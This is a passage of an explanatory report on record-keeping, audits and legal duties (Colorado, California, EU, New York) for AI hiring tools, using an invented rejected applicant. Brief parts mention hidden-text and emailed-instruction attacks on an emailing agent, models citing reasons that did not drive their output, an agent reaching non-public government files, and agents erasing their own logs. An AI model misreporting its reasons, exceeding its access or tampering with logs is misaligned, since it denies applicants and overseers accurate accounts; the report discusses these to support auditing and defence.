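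They have to do this before December, because once the vendor retires the model, rescoring the résumé with a newer one won't show what the old one would have done. The contract should require the vendor to give the employer notice before retiring a model, so that staff have time to rerun the scores in open complaints. Staff also need to know exactly which model version produced each score, for the same reason that testers do. Even then, some evidence will be unavailable because, as Solozobov notes, a customer can't compel a vendor to reveal a commercial model's internal reasoning.

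The model's written reason for Novak's score may not be the real one, because language models can justify an output after the fact by citing considerations that had no effect on it. Staff can test the stated reason by changing one thing in the text at a time. If adding only the missing licence to the garbled text raises the average score from 58 to 80, while adding only a line about leading a team raises it to 59, then a lack of team leadership does not explain Novak's low score. The employer should keep the written reason, since a recruiter may have relied on it, but label it as model output and leave it out of the reply to Novak.

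### Following an agent's steps

An agent needs a longer record, because a single task can involve many actions. Suppose the employer repairs its emailing agent and puts it back into service. A candidate asks for a later interview. The agent reads the email, searches the calendar, moves a second candidate's interview to free a slot, and writes to both. If the second candidate complains, the final email alone won't show why the interview moved.

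*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists what to log each time an agent uses a tool:

- the instruction behind the action
- the agent's permissions at that moment
- what it sent to the tool and what came back
- any other agents that passed the task along
- the result of the policy check
- links to the earlier steps that the action depended on

The links take the most work to record and search, but they would connect the second candidate's lost slot to the first candidate's email. An easy first step is to put the same task number on every entry from the same task. In *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer*, Goli (2026) also wants a record of the documents and messages an agent read before it acted, with their sources and times. That would help the employer trace an action back to an instruction hidden in an email.

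Teams of agents are harder to document. Solozobov rated how many of the schema's six groups different systems could fill without extra logging. Systems with fixed rules could fill five, systems combining a model with rules could fill three, and systems combining a model with a human reviewer could fill one. Teams of agents that delegate work to each other could fill none, because each agent keeps its own notes and may discard them when the task ends. Solozobov expects extra logging to make four of the groups partly available for these teams. These ratings are one author's judgements. The employer's system is a simpler case because it has a single agent with a few tools.

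The employer's approvals should name the recipient and the exact text, because a recruiter who clicks "OK" on a draft has not approved whatever the agent writes next. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) describes an invented firm that claims a person approves every external email. For one message, the agent's log contains a confirmation that someone gave in the chat window, and the mail server's log confirms delivery. But the server that issues permissions has no approval for that recipient and attachment, so the firm did not follow its policy. For another message, the firm has lost an hour of the permission server's log, so nobody can tell whether it followed the policy.

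### Protecting records from changes

A record is poor evidence if the people or software it concerns can rewrite it. Write-once storage is the simplest protection, since it lets staff add entries but not change or delete them.

A hash chain makes changes visible. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from data, and any change to the data produces a different code. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a permission system for agents, includes the previous row's hash in the calculation for each new row. SHA-256 is a standard way to calculate a hash, and in simplified form the rule is:

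hash of row *n* = SHA-256(hash of row *n* − 1, *n*, contents of row *n*)

If someone alters Novak's score after his complaint, the row no longer matches its hash. Replacing that hash breaks the link to the next row. A person who controls the whole table could still recalculate every later hash, so the employer has to keep a copy of the latest one where that person can't change it, for example by sending it to an outside auditor every evening.

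The chain protects only the entries that were added to it. Zhao and colleagues distinguish integrity (nobody has altered the entries) from completeness (every event has an entry). If an agent writes its own log and leaves out an email, the chain remains intact. To find the gap, the employer has to compare the log with one that the agent doesn't write, such as the mail server's. It can also compare the number of uploaded applications with the number of decision records. If there are 300 applications and 299 records, it can look for the missing one. A false entry is harder to catch, because the chain preserves false and true entries alike.

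No agent should be able to edit its own log. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that an attacker who takes over an agent could otherwise erase the evidence. The same restriction would also protect decision records when a recruiter asks the agent to clear out rejected applications.

When staff need to correct a record, Solozobov recommends leaving the original untouched and adding a linked entry. When a recruiter rereads Novak's résumé in November, the outcome goes into a new record that links to the one from September.

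Times are useful only if the clocks agree. If the recruiter's computer runs three minutes slow, the post could appear in the logs to have closed before the last score arrived. All the systems should take the time from one source and store it in one time zone. In two of the platform statements that Brandes examined, the date of the content was a day later than another date in the same statement, possibly because of time zones. Sequence numbers preserve the order of entries within a log even when its clock is wrong.

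### Deciding what to keep and for how long

Full records put applicants' privacy at risk. A year of résumés with scores attached would be valuable to a thief, and Cobbe and colleagues warn that such records may also attract law enforcement or surveillance programmes. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires data minimisation, which means holding only the personal data needed for a given purpose. If everything is recorded, a reviewer may also fail to find the important part. Cobbe and colleagues recommend information that is relevant to the likely reviewer, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible. By that standard, the employer needs a list of the résumés the recruiter opened, but not a video of the recruiter's screen.

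Few people need to see a complete record. Recruiters can have access to current applications, and whoever handles complaints can open a closed record when a complaint arrives. An auditor can often work with applicant numbers instead of names. The employer should also log who opens each record and why.

Solozobov suggests storing hashes in place of personal data. If the system had stored only a hash of the file Novak uploaded, staff could have examined the file only if he still had an unedited copy. They could have used the hash to confirm that the copy matched, but not to recover the original. Hashes also protect short items such as telephone numbers poorly, since someone can hash every possible number and look for a match. Solozobov therefore recommends encryption for anything an auditor may have to read.

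Encryption also lets a company delete personal data without breaking the chain. *aiAuthZ* describes a system that clears the encrypted contents of old rows, marks the rows as redacted and keeps them in place. The chain still works because it covers hashes of the contents, not the encrypted contents. Solozobov describes a variant in which each person's data has its own key, and the company destroys the key. The employer would still know that applicant A-5127 scored 58 and got no interview, but could no longer read the résumé. Solozobov cautions that such methods reduce the conflict with privacy law without removing it.

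The law sets minimum retention periods for some records. Beyond those minimums, the employer should keep résumés and extracted texts for as long as an applicant can bring a claim, and long enough to investigate problems that surface late. When the employer's testers discovered the hidden-text attack in May, staff needed a year of original files to search for earlier cases. Agent logs can also be needed months later. Goli cites an OpenAI agent that reached non-public files on an Australian government portal on 18 June, while the agency responsible received no notice until 10 September. A company that deleted its agent logs after 60 days would have lost the records of such an incident before the notice arrived.

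Within those limits, the employer might delete résumés and extracted texts after 12 months and keep scores, versions and hashes for three years. If an applicant complains, the employer should suspend deletion of the records of everyone who applied for the same post, because Novak's rank depended on 299 other people's scores, and nobody can check those scores without the résumés.

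## What the law requires to be recorded and reviewed

Until now the employer has chosen most of the records it keeps. Colorado's new act on automated decision-making, which the governor signed on 14 May 2026, leaves it less choice. The act applies to decisions that companies make from 1 January 2027.

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers any system that processes personal data and produces output that "materially influences" a consequential decision. To do so, the output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for instance by scoring or ranking people. The employer's ranking meets both conditions because it determines which 30 résumés a recruiter is certain to open.

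The act excludes routine scheduling, so it probably does not cover an agent that books interviews for candidates a recruiter has chosen. It would cover an agent that selected the top ten candidates itself and invited them. The same distinction applies to casual use of chatbots. A recruiter who asks a chatbot to summarize résumés is probably exempt, but one who asks it to pick the best five applicants is using a covered system that may not be in the employer's inventory.

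### What the vendor and the employer owe

The vendor must give the employer a description of the system's intended uses and known harmful uses, the categories of data used in training, the known limitations, and instructions for use, monitoring and human review. It must also report material updates within "a reasonable time", and keep version numbers, change logs and notices for at least three years. It may withhold trade secrets if it tells the employer it has done so.

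These duties give the employer by law some of what it previously had to negotiate, but they don't replace the contract. A reasonable time could fall after the update, and the act doesn't require anyone to keep an old model running while a complaint is investigated. The duties also apply only if the vendor marketed, configured or licensed the system for consequential decisions. A company that builds its own ranking tool on a general-purpose model may get no documentation.

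Before using the system, the employer must clearly notify applicants that it will do so. A prominent notice on the application page is enough. If the decision goes against an applicant, the employer has 30 days to describe the decision and the system's role in it in plain language, and to explain how the applicant can get more information and exercise their rights. An applicant can ask the employer to correct inaccurate personal data and, "to the extent commercially reasonable", to provide human review. For at least three years after the decision, the employer must keep the records it needs to show compliance.

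The act defines human review more strictly than most companies would. The reviewer must be trained in how to review and have the authority to change the decision. They must consider the relevant primary evidence available and must not default to the system's output. They must also have enough information to understand the output's purpose, its limitations and the main factors behind it. In the hiring system the primary evidence is the original résumé, so a reviewer who reads only the extracted text and the score hasn't met the definition.

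### The presumption that a score mattered

The rules that Colorado's attorney general adopted on 19 November 2026 make it harder for companies to avoid these requirements by arguing that a recruiter made the decision and the score played no real part. Under Rule 6.2, the state presumes that a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person materially influenced the decision if the deployer reviewed it before or during the decision-making process. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter article for recruiters, quotes the adopted text.

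In Rule 6.3's hiring example, a manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and also looks at each one's AI score. The presumption still applies because the manager saw the score, but the manager can probably rebut it with evidence of the review. A manager who takes the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else cannot rebut it.

The evidence can show that the person who decided independently analysed substantial information other than the output, and had the time, authority and expertise to do so. A company can also point to a decision that went against the output. Such a decision needs careful handling as evidence, because recruiters have few reasons to disagree with a good ranking, and a manager who wants evidence for the file could easily produce pointless disagreements.

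The employer has no rebuttal for Peter Novak, the applicant whose résumé the software scrambled, because its own record shows that the recruiter saw his rank and never opened his file. It might have a case for the 54 applicants whose résumés the recruiter did open, but its records don't yet support one because they list the files and not the time spent on them. At three minutes each, 54 résumés take 2 hours and 42 minutes, so a log showing that the recruiter finished in 20 minutes would undermine its case. The employer should therefore record when the recruiter opens and closes each file, and a one-line reason for each rejection in the recruiter's own words.

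If the presumption is not rebutted, the act covers the decision and its duties apply. Staney points out that coverage doesn't settle whether anyone discriminated. Existing anti-discrimination law governs that question. The act divides fault between vendor and employer according to what each did, and it voids contract terms that would make one pay for the other's discrimination.

### Adopted, but on hold

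As of early December 2026, Colorado cannot enforce the act. The rules were not yet final when Staney wrote on 3 December, and a federal court order blocks enforcement. The order, issued on 27 April, came after Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the 2024 AI act that the new act replaces. Proskauer's *Major Developments Put Colorado's AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation* quotes the order, which bars the state from enforcing the 2024 act or any law that replaces it until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction.

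xAI has 28 days from the final adoption of the rules to make that request. Counting from 19 November, it would have until 17 December, and a ruling would probably push the end of the ban past 1 January. If the count starts only when the rules become final, the ban will last longer. According to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026), the order also protects companies from penalties for violations that occur before the ban ends.

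The duties still begin on 1 January. A company that waits for the court runs little risk of a penalty in the meantime, but it may then have two weeks to train reviewers and change its record-keeping.

### One rejection, day by day

Suppose that Novak lives in Colorado and is rejected in September 2027, and that the rules apply as adopted. The act sets the 30-day limit and the three-year period. The other deadlines come from the rules, as Staney reports them.

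| Date | What has to happen | Record that proves it |
|---|---|---|
| By 3 September | The employer tells applicants that it uses the system | Dated copy of the application page |
| 18 September | The post closes and Novak gets a standard rejection. The 30 days begin. | Decision record, with the time of the email |
| 18 October | Last day to describe the decision, the system's role and Novak's rights | Copy of the letter, and the mail server's delivery log |
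| 2 November | Novak asks for more information and for a human review | His letter, stamped with the date of receipt |
| 12 November | Last day to confirm the request for review (10 days) | Copy of the confirmation |
| 17 November | Last day to name the system, its version and its developer, and the types and sources of data (15 days) | The reply, the version number in the decision record, and the vendor's documents |
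| 17 December | Last day to finish the review (45 days) | The reviewer's notes, training record and written authority, and the log of files opened |
| 18 September 2030 | First day on which the employer may delete its proof of compliance | Deletion log |

The standard rejection email would not meet the October deadline because it didn't mention the system. The November reply would tell Novak only that a named product had used his résumé, which he already knew. It would not tell him that the product had lost his forklift licence.

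His right to correct data could help more. The scrambled text is inaccurate personal data, so he can ask the employer to fix it. But the act doesn't require scores to be corrected, so his score of 58 could remain even after the text is fixed, and only the human review reopens the decision.

According to Staney, the rules forbid using AI in that review. The reviewer can read the original résumé and compare it with the job description, but shouldn't use a model to summarise it. Staff can still rescore the garbled and corrected texts to find the fault, but only as a separate investigation.

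Even with complete records, a review may come too late to help the applicant. The act gives an employer 30 days to tell an applicant about the system and another 45 to review the decision. By then somebody else probably has the job, and the act doesn't require the employer to hold it open. An employer that wants the review to matter would send the full disclosure with the rejection and finish the review within a week or two.

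Novak's complaint already stops the employer from deleting his résumé after 12 months. The employer should keep the file for the full three years to show that the reviewer considered primary material.

### Objections to the Colorado rules

Business groups objected most to the timing. AFSA (2026), which represents consumer lenders, said in its September comments on the first draft that companies might have two months or less to comply once the requirements were settled. It argued that this was too little time to set up human review with qualified reviewers, training, access to evidence and tracking. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, wrote for the US Chamber of Commerce that the duties should either begin at least twelve months after the final rules are published or be phased in. The Chamber also wanted the state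 to publish an estimate of the costs.

The attorney general's office replied that it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" and use its discretion while companies adapted. Crenshaw answered, correctly, that such a statement defines nothing and does not bind later decisions. But the act itself also protects companies. Until 2030, it gives them 60 days to correct a violation if the attorney general thinks it can be corrected, unless they broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, which gives individuals no new right to sue.

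How much work the reviews will take depends on what share of rejected applicants ask for one, which nobody knows yet. If the employer rejected 11,500 applicants a year in Colorado and 2 per cent asked for a review, spending half an hour on each review would take 115 hours. At 10 per cent, it would take 575 hours, about a third of a full-time job. In either case, the preparation that AFSA describes comes before the reviews.

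The Chamber also asked the attorney general to narrow the presumption to the standard in the act. The act authorises rules on the meaning of "materially influence" and explicitly mentions presumptions. Crenshaw fairly notes that a recruiter can see a score without being swayed by it. But only the employer has evidence of what its recruiter did, so it is reasonable to make the employer produce it.

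CCIA (2026), a trade association of technology companies, complained in July that Colorado's threshold is far lower than California's. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that business groups also raised conflicts with existing laws at the public hearing on 26 October. The act partly addresses these conflicts for lenders, who can use a notice that federal credit law already requires if it also contains the information Colorado requires.

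Consumer groups, by contrast, called for stronger rules. They included the Consumer Federation of America, Fairplay, and EPIC, a privacy organisation that testified at the same hearing. Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student, made the most detailed argument on records in Contestability's *Making review rights usable*. Thornhill argues that people need to know the grounds for a decision before they can challenge it, and asks for reasons specific to each decision and records of what reviewers considered.

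Novak's case supports Thornhill. An applicant who learns only that the system used "résumé data" has no reason to suspect the extractor. The list of evidence in Rule 6.3 would encourage employers to record what their recruiters read, but it serves employers that want to escape the act's duties and doesn't give applicants access to the record.

### California

California's regulations on automated decisions take effect on the same day as Colorado's act but cover fewer systems, according to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026). They apply only to businesses above one of three thresholds: roughly $28 million in annual revenue, the personal information of 100,000 consumers or households a year, or more than half of revenue from selling or sharing such information. Colorado's act has no minimum size and also covers non-profit organisations.

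The larger difference is that California's rules cover a system only if the business uses its output to make a significant decision without human involvement. A person is involved if they know how to interpret the output, review it along with any other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. By that test, the recruiter was probably involved in the decisions on the 54 résumés she opened. For the other 246 applicants, she reviewed only their place on a list, so the employer should assume that the rules cover them.

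California's notice has to contain more than Colorado's, including how the system works and what happens to people who opt out. Applicants there can ask how the system used their information, what output it produced and how the business used that output. Novak would therefore learn his score in California if he asked, but Colorado's act doesn't require the employer to disclose it.

Businesses must also offer either a way to opt out or an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. An exception applies to a system that a business uses solely to assess ability for a hiring decision, provided that the system works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. An employer relying on the exception will need evidence of both. The comparison of matched résumés would help show that the system doesn't discriminate. The employer will have less evidence that the system works, because it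 doesn't know how the people it rejected would have performed.

California's privacy regulations require businesses to keep records of consumers' requests for 24 months, and risk assessments for five years or as long as the processing continues, whichever is longer. The state's civil rights regulations, in force since October 2025, require employers to keep data from automated hiring systems for four years. For a company covered by both sets of regulations, sorting records by type is better than keeping everything for the longest period that applies, which would be simplest but is hard to square with its privacy duties.

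Another California law, SB 947, takes effect on 1 July 2027 and is mainly meant to stop employers from disciplining or dismissing workers based on software alone. It doesn't help rejected applicants such as Novak. If the employer later used attendance scores to decide which warehouse staff to dismiss, it would need records of what the manager checked besides the score.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act regulates systems by their use and classes those that filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk. Most of the duties for such systems were due to apply in August 2026. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI inside products that already have their own safety laws, such as machinery, the new date is 2 August 2028.

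From then on, the provider (the Act's term for the developer) must write technical documentation before selling the system and keep the documentation for ten years. It must build the system to log events automatically and to let people oversee it effectively. The Act names one danger in particular, automation bias, which is the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and monitor the system. It must also keep the logs under its control for at least six months, which is short for faults that surface late. An employer must also inform workers and their representatives before using such a system at work, and tell applicants that it is using one.

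Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to a clear explanation of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. This right applies to high-risk systems. The amendment delayed the rules that define those systems, so the right will probably have little effect before December 2027.

European data protection law already provides a similar right. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-rating company. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula or a description of every computing step would not be enough. The company might satisfy the duty by explaining how different data would have changed the result.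 If it claims a trade secret, it must show the material to a court or regulator, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation.

The employer could give Novak such an explanation in one sentence by telling him that restoring the forklift licence raised his average score from 58 to 80.

This right covers decisions based solely on automated processing. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the same court held that producing a score can be such a decision if another company draws strongly on it. An employer could argue that a recruiter makes the decision here, but that argument is weaker for applicants whose résumés nobody opened than for those whose résumés the recruiter read. Article 86 should eventually help the applicants whose résumés were read, since it doesn't require the decision to be fully automated.

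| | Colorado | California privacy rules | EU AI Act | EU data protection law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2027, with enforcement on hold | 1 January 2027 | 2 December 2027 for hiring systems | In force |
| What brings a hiring system in | Its output affects the decision | Nobody meaningfully reviews its output, and the business is large enough | It filters applications or evaluates candidates | It decides alone, or someone relies heavily on its score |
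| What a rejected applicant can get | The system's role, correction of data, human review | The output and how the business used it, and sometimes an appeal | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | An explanation of how the system used their data, and human intervention |
| Minimum period for records | Three years after the decision | 24 months for requests, five years for risk assessments | Six months for logs, ten years for the provider's documentation | None fixed, but the company must be able to show compliance |

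### Who has to test

Only one of these laws expressly requires adversarial testing, and the requirement applies to only a few developers. Article 55 of the AI Act covers providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, a class presumed to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. These providers must evaluate their models, conduct adversarial testing and document it. This duty has applied since August 2025, and the July amendment did not change it. The results go to the EU's AI Office and national authorities on request, so a customer may never see them.

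The Act requires something close to red teaming for high-risk systems, though it doesn't use the term. Providers must test a system before they sell it, against measures and thresholds set in advance, and must make it resilient against people who try to manipulate its inputs. The seller of a hiring system probably couldn't show such resilience without testing it with hidden text. Deployers must monitor a system, but the Act doesn't require them to test it with attacks.

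Colorado's current act does not require testing. The 2024 act would have required deployers to carry out impact assessments, but the legislature dropped that requirement. Vendors must still disclose "known" limitations, but a vendor that never looks for weaknesses will know of fewer. Buyers should ask how the vendor looked for weaknesses, as well as what it found.

California's civil rights regulations address bias testing indirectly, by allowing a court in a discrimination case to consider whether an employer tested for bias, how recent and thorough the tests were, and what the employer did about the results. A record of the employer's comparison of career breaks and its subsequent removal of the scoring instruction could help its defence. A record showing that it found the same problem and changed nothing could weaken that defence.

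None of these laws would have required the employer to run its May and June exercises. But Colorado requires the employer to describe the system's limits to a reviewer, and it would struggle to do that if it had never tried to find them.

### Whether reviewers correct mistakes

All these laws put some trust in human review. Experiments suggest that people with every opportunity to disagree with a system often don't.

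In a study described in 2022, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, then at Harvard, hired 181 professional recruiters to judge applicants' mathematical ability from 44 résumés, with advice from AI systems of differing quality. Recruiters with the better AI made less effort and were less accurate than those with the worse one, apparently because they had stopped checking its advice. If that holds more widely, each improvement in the employer's model will make its recruiters less likely to notice the remaining mistakes.

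Human reviewers can also adopt the bias in AI recommendations. In an experiment reported in 2025 by Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington, 528 people chose candidates for 16 occupations. Without AI, or with neutral recommendations, they selected candidates of different races at similar rates. When the recommendations favoured one group, participants favoured it too, up to 90 per cent of the time. Some were influenced even though they thought the advice was poor.

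The European Commission's Joint Research Centre found much the same in a test of 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one designed to be fair. In interviews, some said they put their company's interests before fairness and wanted guidance on when to overrule the system.

Review helps in some conditions. A 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to outperform both when people were better at the task than the AI. A garbled two-column résumé is such a case, because anyone who looks at the page can read the columns. People probably don't have that advantage when judging which of two good supervisors will last longer in the job.

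Participants in these hiring experiments saw information about the candidates and made the final decision, which is much of what an employer must prove under Rule 6.3. A file can therefore satisfy the rule even if the reviewer deferred to the score. The presumption is still useful because it exposes cases in which there was no review at all, but proof that a review took place shouldn't be treated as proof that it was effective.

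In a 2021 experiment, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that people relied less on wrong AI advice when the design forced them to think first, for example by making their own decision before seeing the AI's, though people also liked those designs least. For Novak's review, the employer could have the second recruiter read the original résumé and write down a judgement before seeing the score. The two timestamped entries would be better evidence of independence than a ticked box.

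The employer can measure whether its reviewers catch mistakes by planting some in a practice set for a job that doesn't exist. Suppose it includes 40 invented résumés with plainly wrong scores, and the reviewers correct 30 of those scores. They have caught 75 per cent of the errors, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 60 to 86 per cent. The set should also contain correct scores, because a reviewer who overturned every score would catch every error.

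Even excellent reviewers see only the cases that are brought to them. The software garbles the résumés of about 24 applicants a year without warning, and perhaps one or two of them will ask for a review. When the second recruiter finds the missing licence, the employer should look for the other affected applicants and contact them without waiting for complaints.

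## How auditors use the records, and whether people trust the result

A human review reopens one decision because somebody complained, while an audit also covers applicants who never complained. Suppose the employer hires an auditor after recruiters have used the ranking for a year, when there are 12,000 decision records to examine.

### Checking the records

The auditor and the employer agree on the criteria in writing before anyone opens a record. "Recruiters opened every flagged résumé in the original" is a usable criterion because the auditor can check it against the log of opened files. "The system is fair" is too vague, because two careful people could read the same records and disagree. The employer can take many of its criteria from the July release decision, the vendor's contract and the Colorado act. The two sides also need to define a defect, which here means a record from which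 a stranger couldn't reconstruct the decision.

Next the auditor checks for missing records by comparing them with another source. For example, the auditor might pick 40 applicants from the mail server's log of confirmation emails and ask for each one's record. The auditor, not the employer, must choose the applicants. Because the employer deletes résumés after 12 months, the auditor should either draw samples every quarter or have the employer suspend deletion until the audit is over.

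The auditor then picks 60 records at random and traces each outcome back through the rank and the score to the text the model read and the file the applicant uploaded. If none of the 60 is defective, the auditor can say with 95 per cent confidence, by the 3/*n* rule, that the defect rate is below about 5 per cent. There could still be nearly 600 defective records a year. One defect among the 60 would raise the limit to about 7.7 per cent. To bring the limit below 1 per cent, the auditor would have to check 299 records and find no defects.

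This check would probably miss what happened to Peter Novak, whose forklift licence disappeared from his résumé when the software scrambled the text. His record is complete, so it isn't defective under the agreed definition. The software garbles about 24 résumés in 12,000 without warning, so a sample of 60 has an 11 per cent chance of including one or more of them. Checking every file for one symptom is a better way to find rare faults. The auditor could run a different extraction program on all the stored résumés, compare its text with the text the model received, and read the résumés for which the two versions differ most.

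Rerunning a sample shows whether the recorded versions and settings produced the recorded scores. The vendor retired one model in December, so the auditor can rerun only résumés scored since then. Suppose the auditor rescores 50 of them ten times each. If nothing has changed, the original score is one more draw from the same distribution, and it should lie above or below all ten new scores about 2 times in 11, or for about nine of the 50 résumés. The number will be lower if many scores are tied. If 30 of the original scores fall outside the range of the new ones, something has changed that nobody recorded, perhaps a default setting at the vendor.

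### The impact ratio

The auditor also has to look for patterns that no single record could reveal. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, describe the usual measure in American hiring, the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / highest selection rate of any group

During the year, the employer's recruiters shortlisted 900 of 6,000 applicants in one group (15 per cent) and 660 of 6,000 in another (11 per cent). The second group's impact ratio is 0.11 / 0.15, or about 0.73. US federal guidelines generally treat a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, as evidence of adverse impact. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal laws against job discrimination, calls this threshold "merely a rule of thumb".

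The 95 per cent confidence interval for the employer's ratio runs from about 0.67 to 0.81. It excludes 1, the ratio expected if both groups had equal prospects, so chance is a poor explanation for the gap between them. But the interval just includes 0.8, so the auditor shouldn't put too much weight on the ratio being below that threshold. The ratio would have been exactly 0.8 if another 60 people from the second group had been shortlisted.

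The ratio can't show why the gap exists. These invented figures would produce it without any difference in how recruiters treated the two groups:

| Posts | First group shortlisted | Second group shortlisted |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 800 of 4,000 (20%) | 480 of 2,400 (20%) |
| Office | 100 of 2,000 (5%) | 180 of 3,600 (5%) |
| All | 900 of 6,000 (15%) | 660 of 6,000 (11%) |

The second group did worse overall because more of its members applied for office posts, where competition was stiffer. The auditor should therefore also calculate the ratio for each kind of post, because pooling the posts can create or hide a gap.

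If the gap remains within each kind of job, the decision records can help show where it arose. Suppose the second group's chance of having a résumé read is 0.76 of the first group's, and its chance of reaching the shortlist once read is 0.96 of the first group's. Its overall chance of being shortlisted is then 0.73 of the first group's (0.76 × 0.96), and most of that gap arose before recruiters read any résumés. The employer would need to examine the ranking rather than its recruiters.

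Even that would not settle whether the employer had broken the law. US disparate-impact claims concern a practice's effect, whatever its intent. An employer can defend the practice as job-related and necessary for the business, and the claimant can reply that a less harmful alternative would have worked. Federal agencies are also less likely to bring such cases now. An April 2025 executive order told them to give disparate impact low priority, but applicants can still sue (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*).

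A ratio above 0.8 doesn't clear the employer either. If recruiters had shortlisted 15 per cent of one group and 12.75 per cent of the other, the ratio would be 0.85. But with 6,000 people in each group, chance alone would produce a gap that wide less than once in a thousand times.

The audit report should give the criteria, how the auditor chose each sample, the ratios with their intervals, and every exception with the employer's reply. It should also list what the auditor asked for and didn't get. Many people will read only the summary, so the auditor must not shorten "no defects in 60 records" to "no defects" there. The auditor should send the report to both the board and the system's manager, with a date for checking what the employer has done about it.

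### Compulsory audits in New York

New York City was the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Under Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, an employer that uses a covered tool must have an independent auditor audit it every year, publish a summary with impact ratios by sex, race and ethnicity, and notify candidates. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) puts the penalty at up to $1,500 per violation per day. The law sets no minimum ratio, so it would allow an employer to publish a ratio of 0.4 and keep using the tool, though other discrimination laws would still apply.

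The law covers a tool if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two companies with identical software can therefore have different duties, and each company decides for itself whether the law applies. The employer in the example could argue that its tool isn't covered because its recruiters read about 54 résumés for each post and make up their own minds.

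*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) investigated what a job seeker could learn under this law. In autumn 2023, 155 students searched for audit reports and notices from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, and only 11 employers had published both.

Employers with no report did not necessarily break the law. They might not use such software, might have decided that the law didn't apply, might still be looking for an auditor, or might be withholding a bad result. Outsiders can't tell which, a condition the researchers call "null compliance". When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them.

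The published results looked very good, with only 9 of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, if not most, fell short of that level, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't publish it. The law gives companies a reason not to publish. A low ratio is useful to anyone who wants to sue, while Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine for not publishing at $547,500 a year.

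Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find up to November 2024, which came to 116 audits in 44 reports. At least one ratio was below 0.8 in 53 per cent of the audits. This is compatible with the earlier result because one audit can contain dozens of ratios, and an audit is included in the 53 per cent if just one of them is below 0.8.

In 83 per cent of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was missing, which could hide a gap between groups. Suppose a group has 3,000 known applicants and a selection rate of 13.5 per cent, while the most successful group has a rate of 15 per cent, giving a ratio of 0.90. If another 500 applicants gave no details, and all of them belonged to the first group and were rejected, its true ratio would be 0.77. On this worst-case assumption, 70 per cent of the ratios in the study could have been below 0.8. If the applicants with missing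 details resembled the known ones, the share would be 28 per cent.

Some audits used no data from real applicants, and at least one relied on scores from a random-number generator. Employers may also pool their data with other users of the same tool, so an audit on a company's website may include little or no data from its own hiring.

The law's measure for scoring tools compares the share of each group that scores above the median, so it can miss a disparity at the cut-off recruiters use. The employer's recruiters start with the top 30 of 300 applicants. Two groups of equal size could each have half their members above the median, giving a ratio of 1, while 12 per cent of one group and 8 per cent of the other reach the top 30, giving a ratio of 0.67.

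Enforcement was weak too. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the city agency that enforces the law. DLA Piper reports that the auditors made test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools, and 75 per cent of the calls never reached the agency. The agency had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The law relies on complaints, but applicants who don't know that software ranked them have no reason to complain, and any who tried might not have reached the agency.

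The agency accepted most of the recommendations and promised better complaint handling and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools. It has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, and more staff and money. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) lists algorithmic decisions among his early priorities, and The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that his AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. These are good reasons to expect more enforcement, but they don't show that it has happened. As of 2025, Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law.

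### Who audits and who pays

| Auditor | Access | Independence |
|---|---|---|
| The employer's own auditors | Staff, logs and the system itself, throughout the year | Weak, because managers control their budget and careers |
| A firm the employer hires | Whatever the contract allows, but seldom the vendor's training data | Moderate, because the employer can choose another firm next year |
| An auditor the regulator appoints | Whatever the law lets the auditor demand, including from the vendor if it covers vendors | Strongest, provided that the employer neither chooses nor directly pays the auditor |

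Internal auditors are the most likely to notice that recruiters have started skipping the random sample, and they can report it the same month. Customers give more weight to an outside firm's opinion. But as Wright and colleagues point out, neither the employer nor a firm it hires usually has direct access to the vendor's software and training data, and New York's law places no duty on the vendor. The employer should therefore write that access into its contract with the vendor before it needs an audit.

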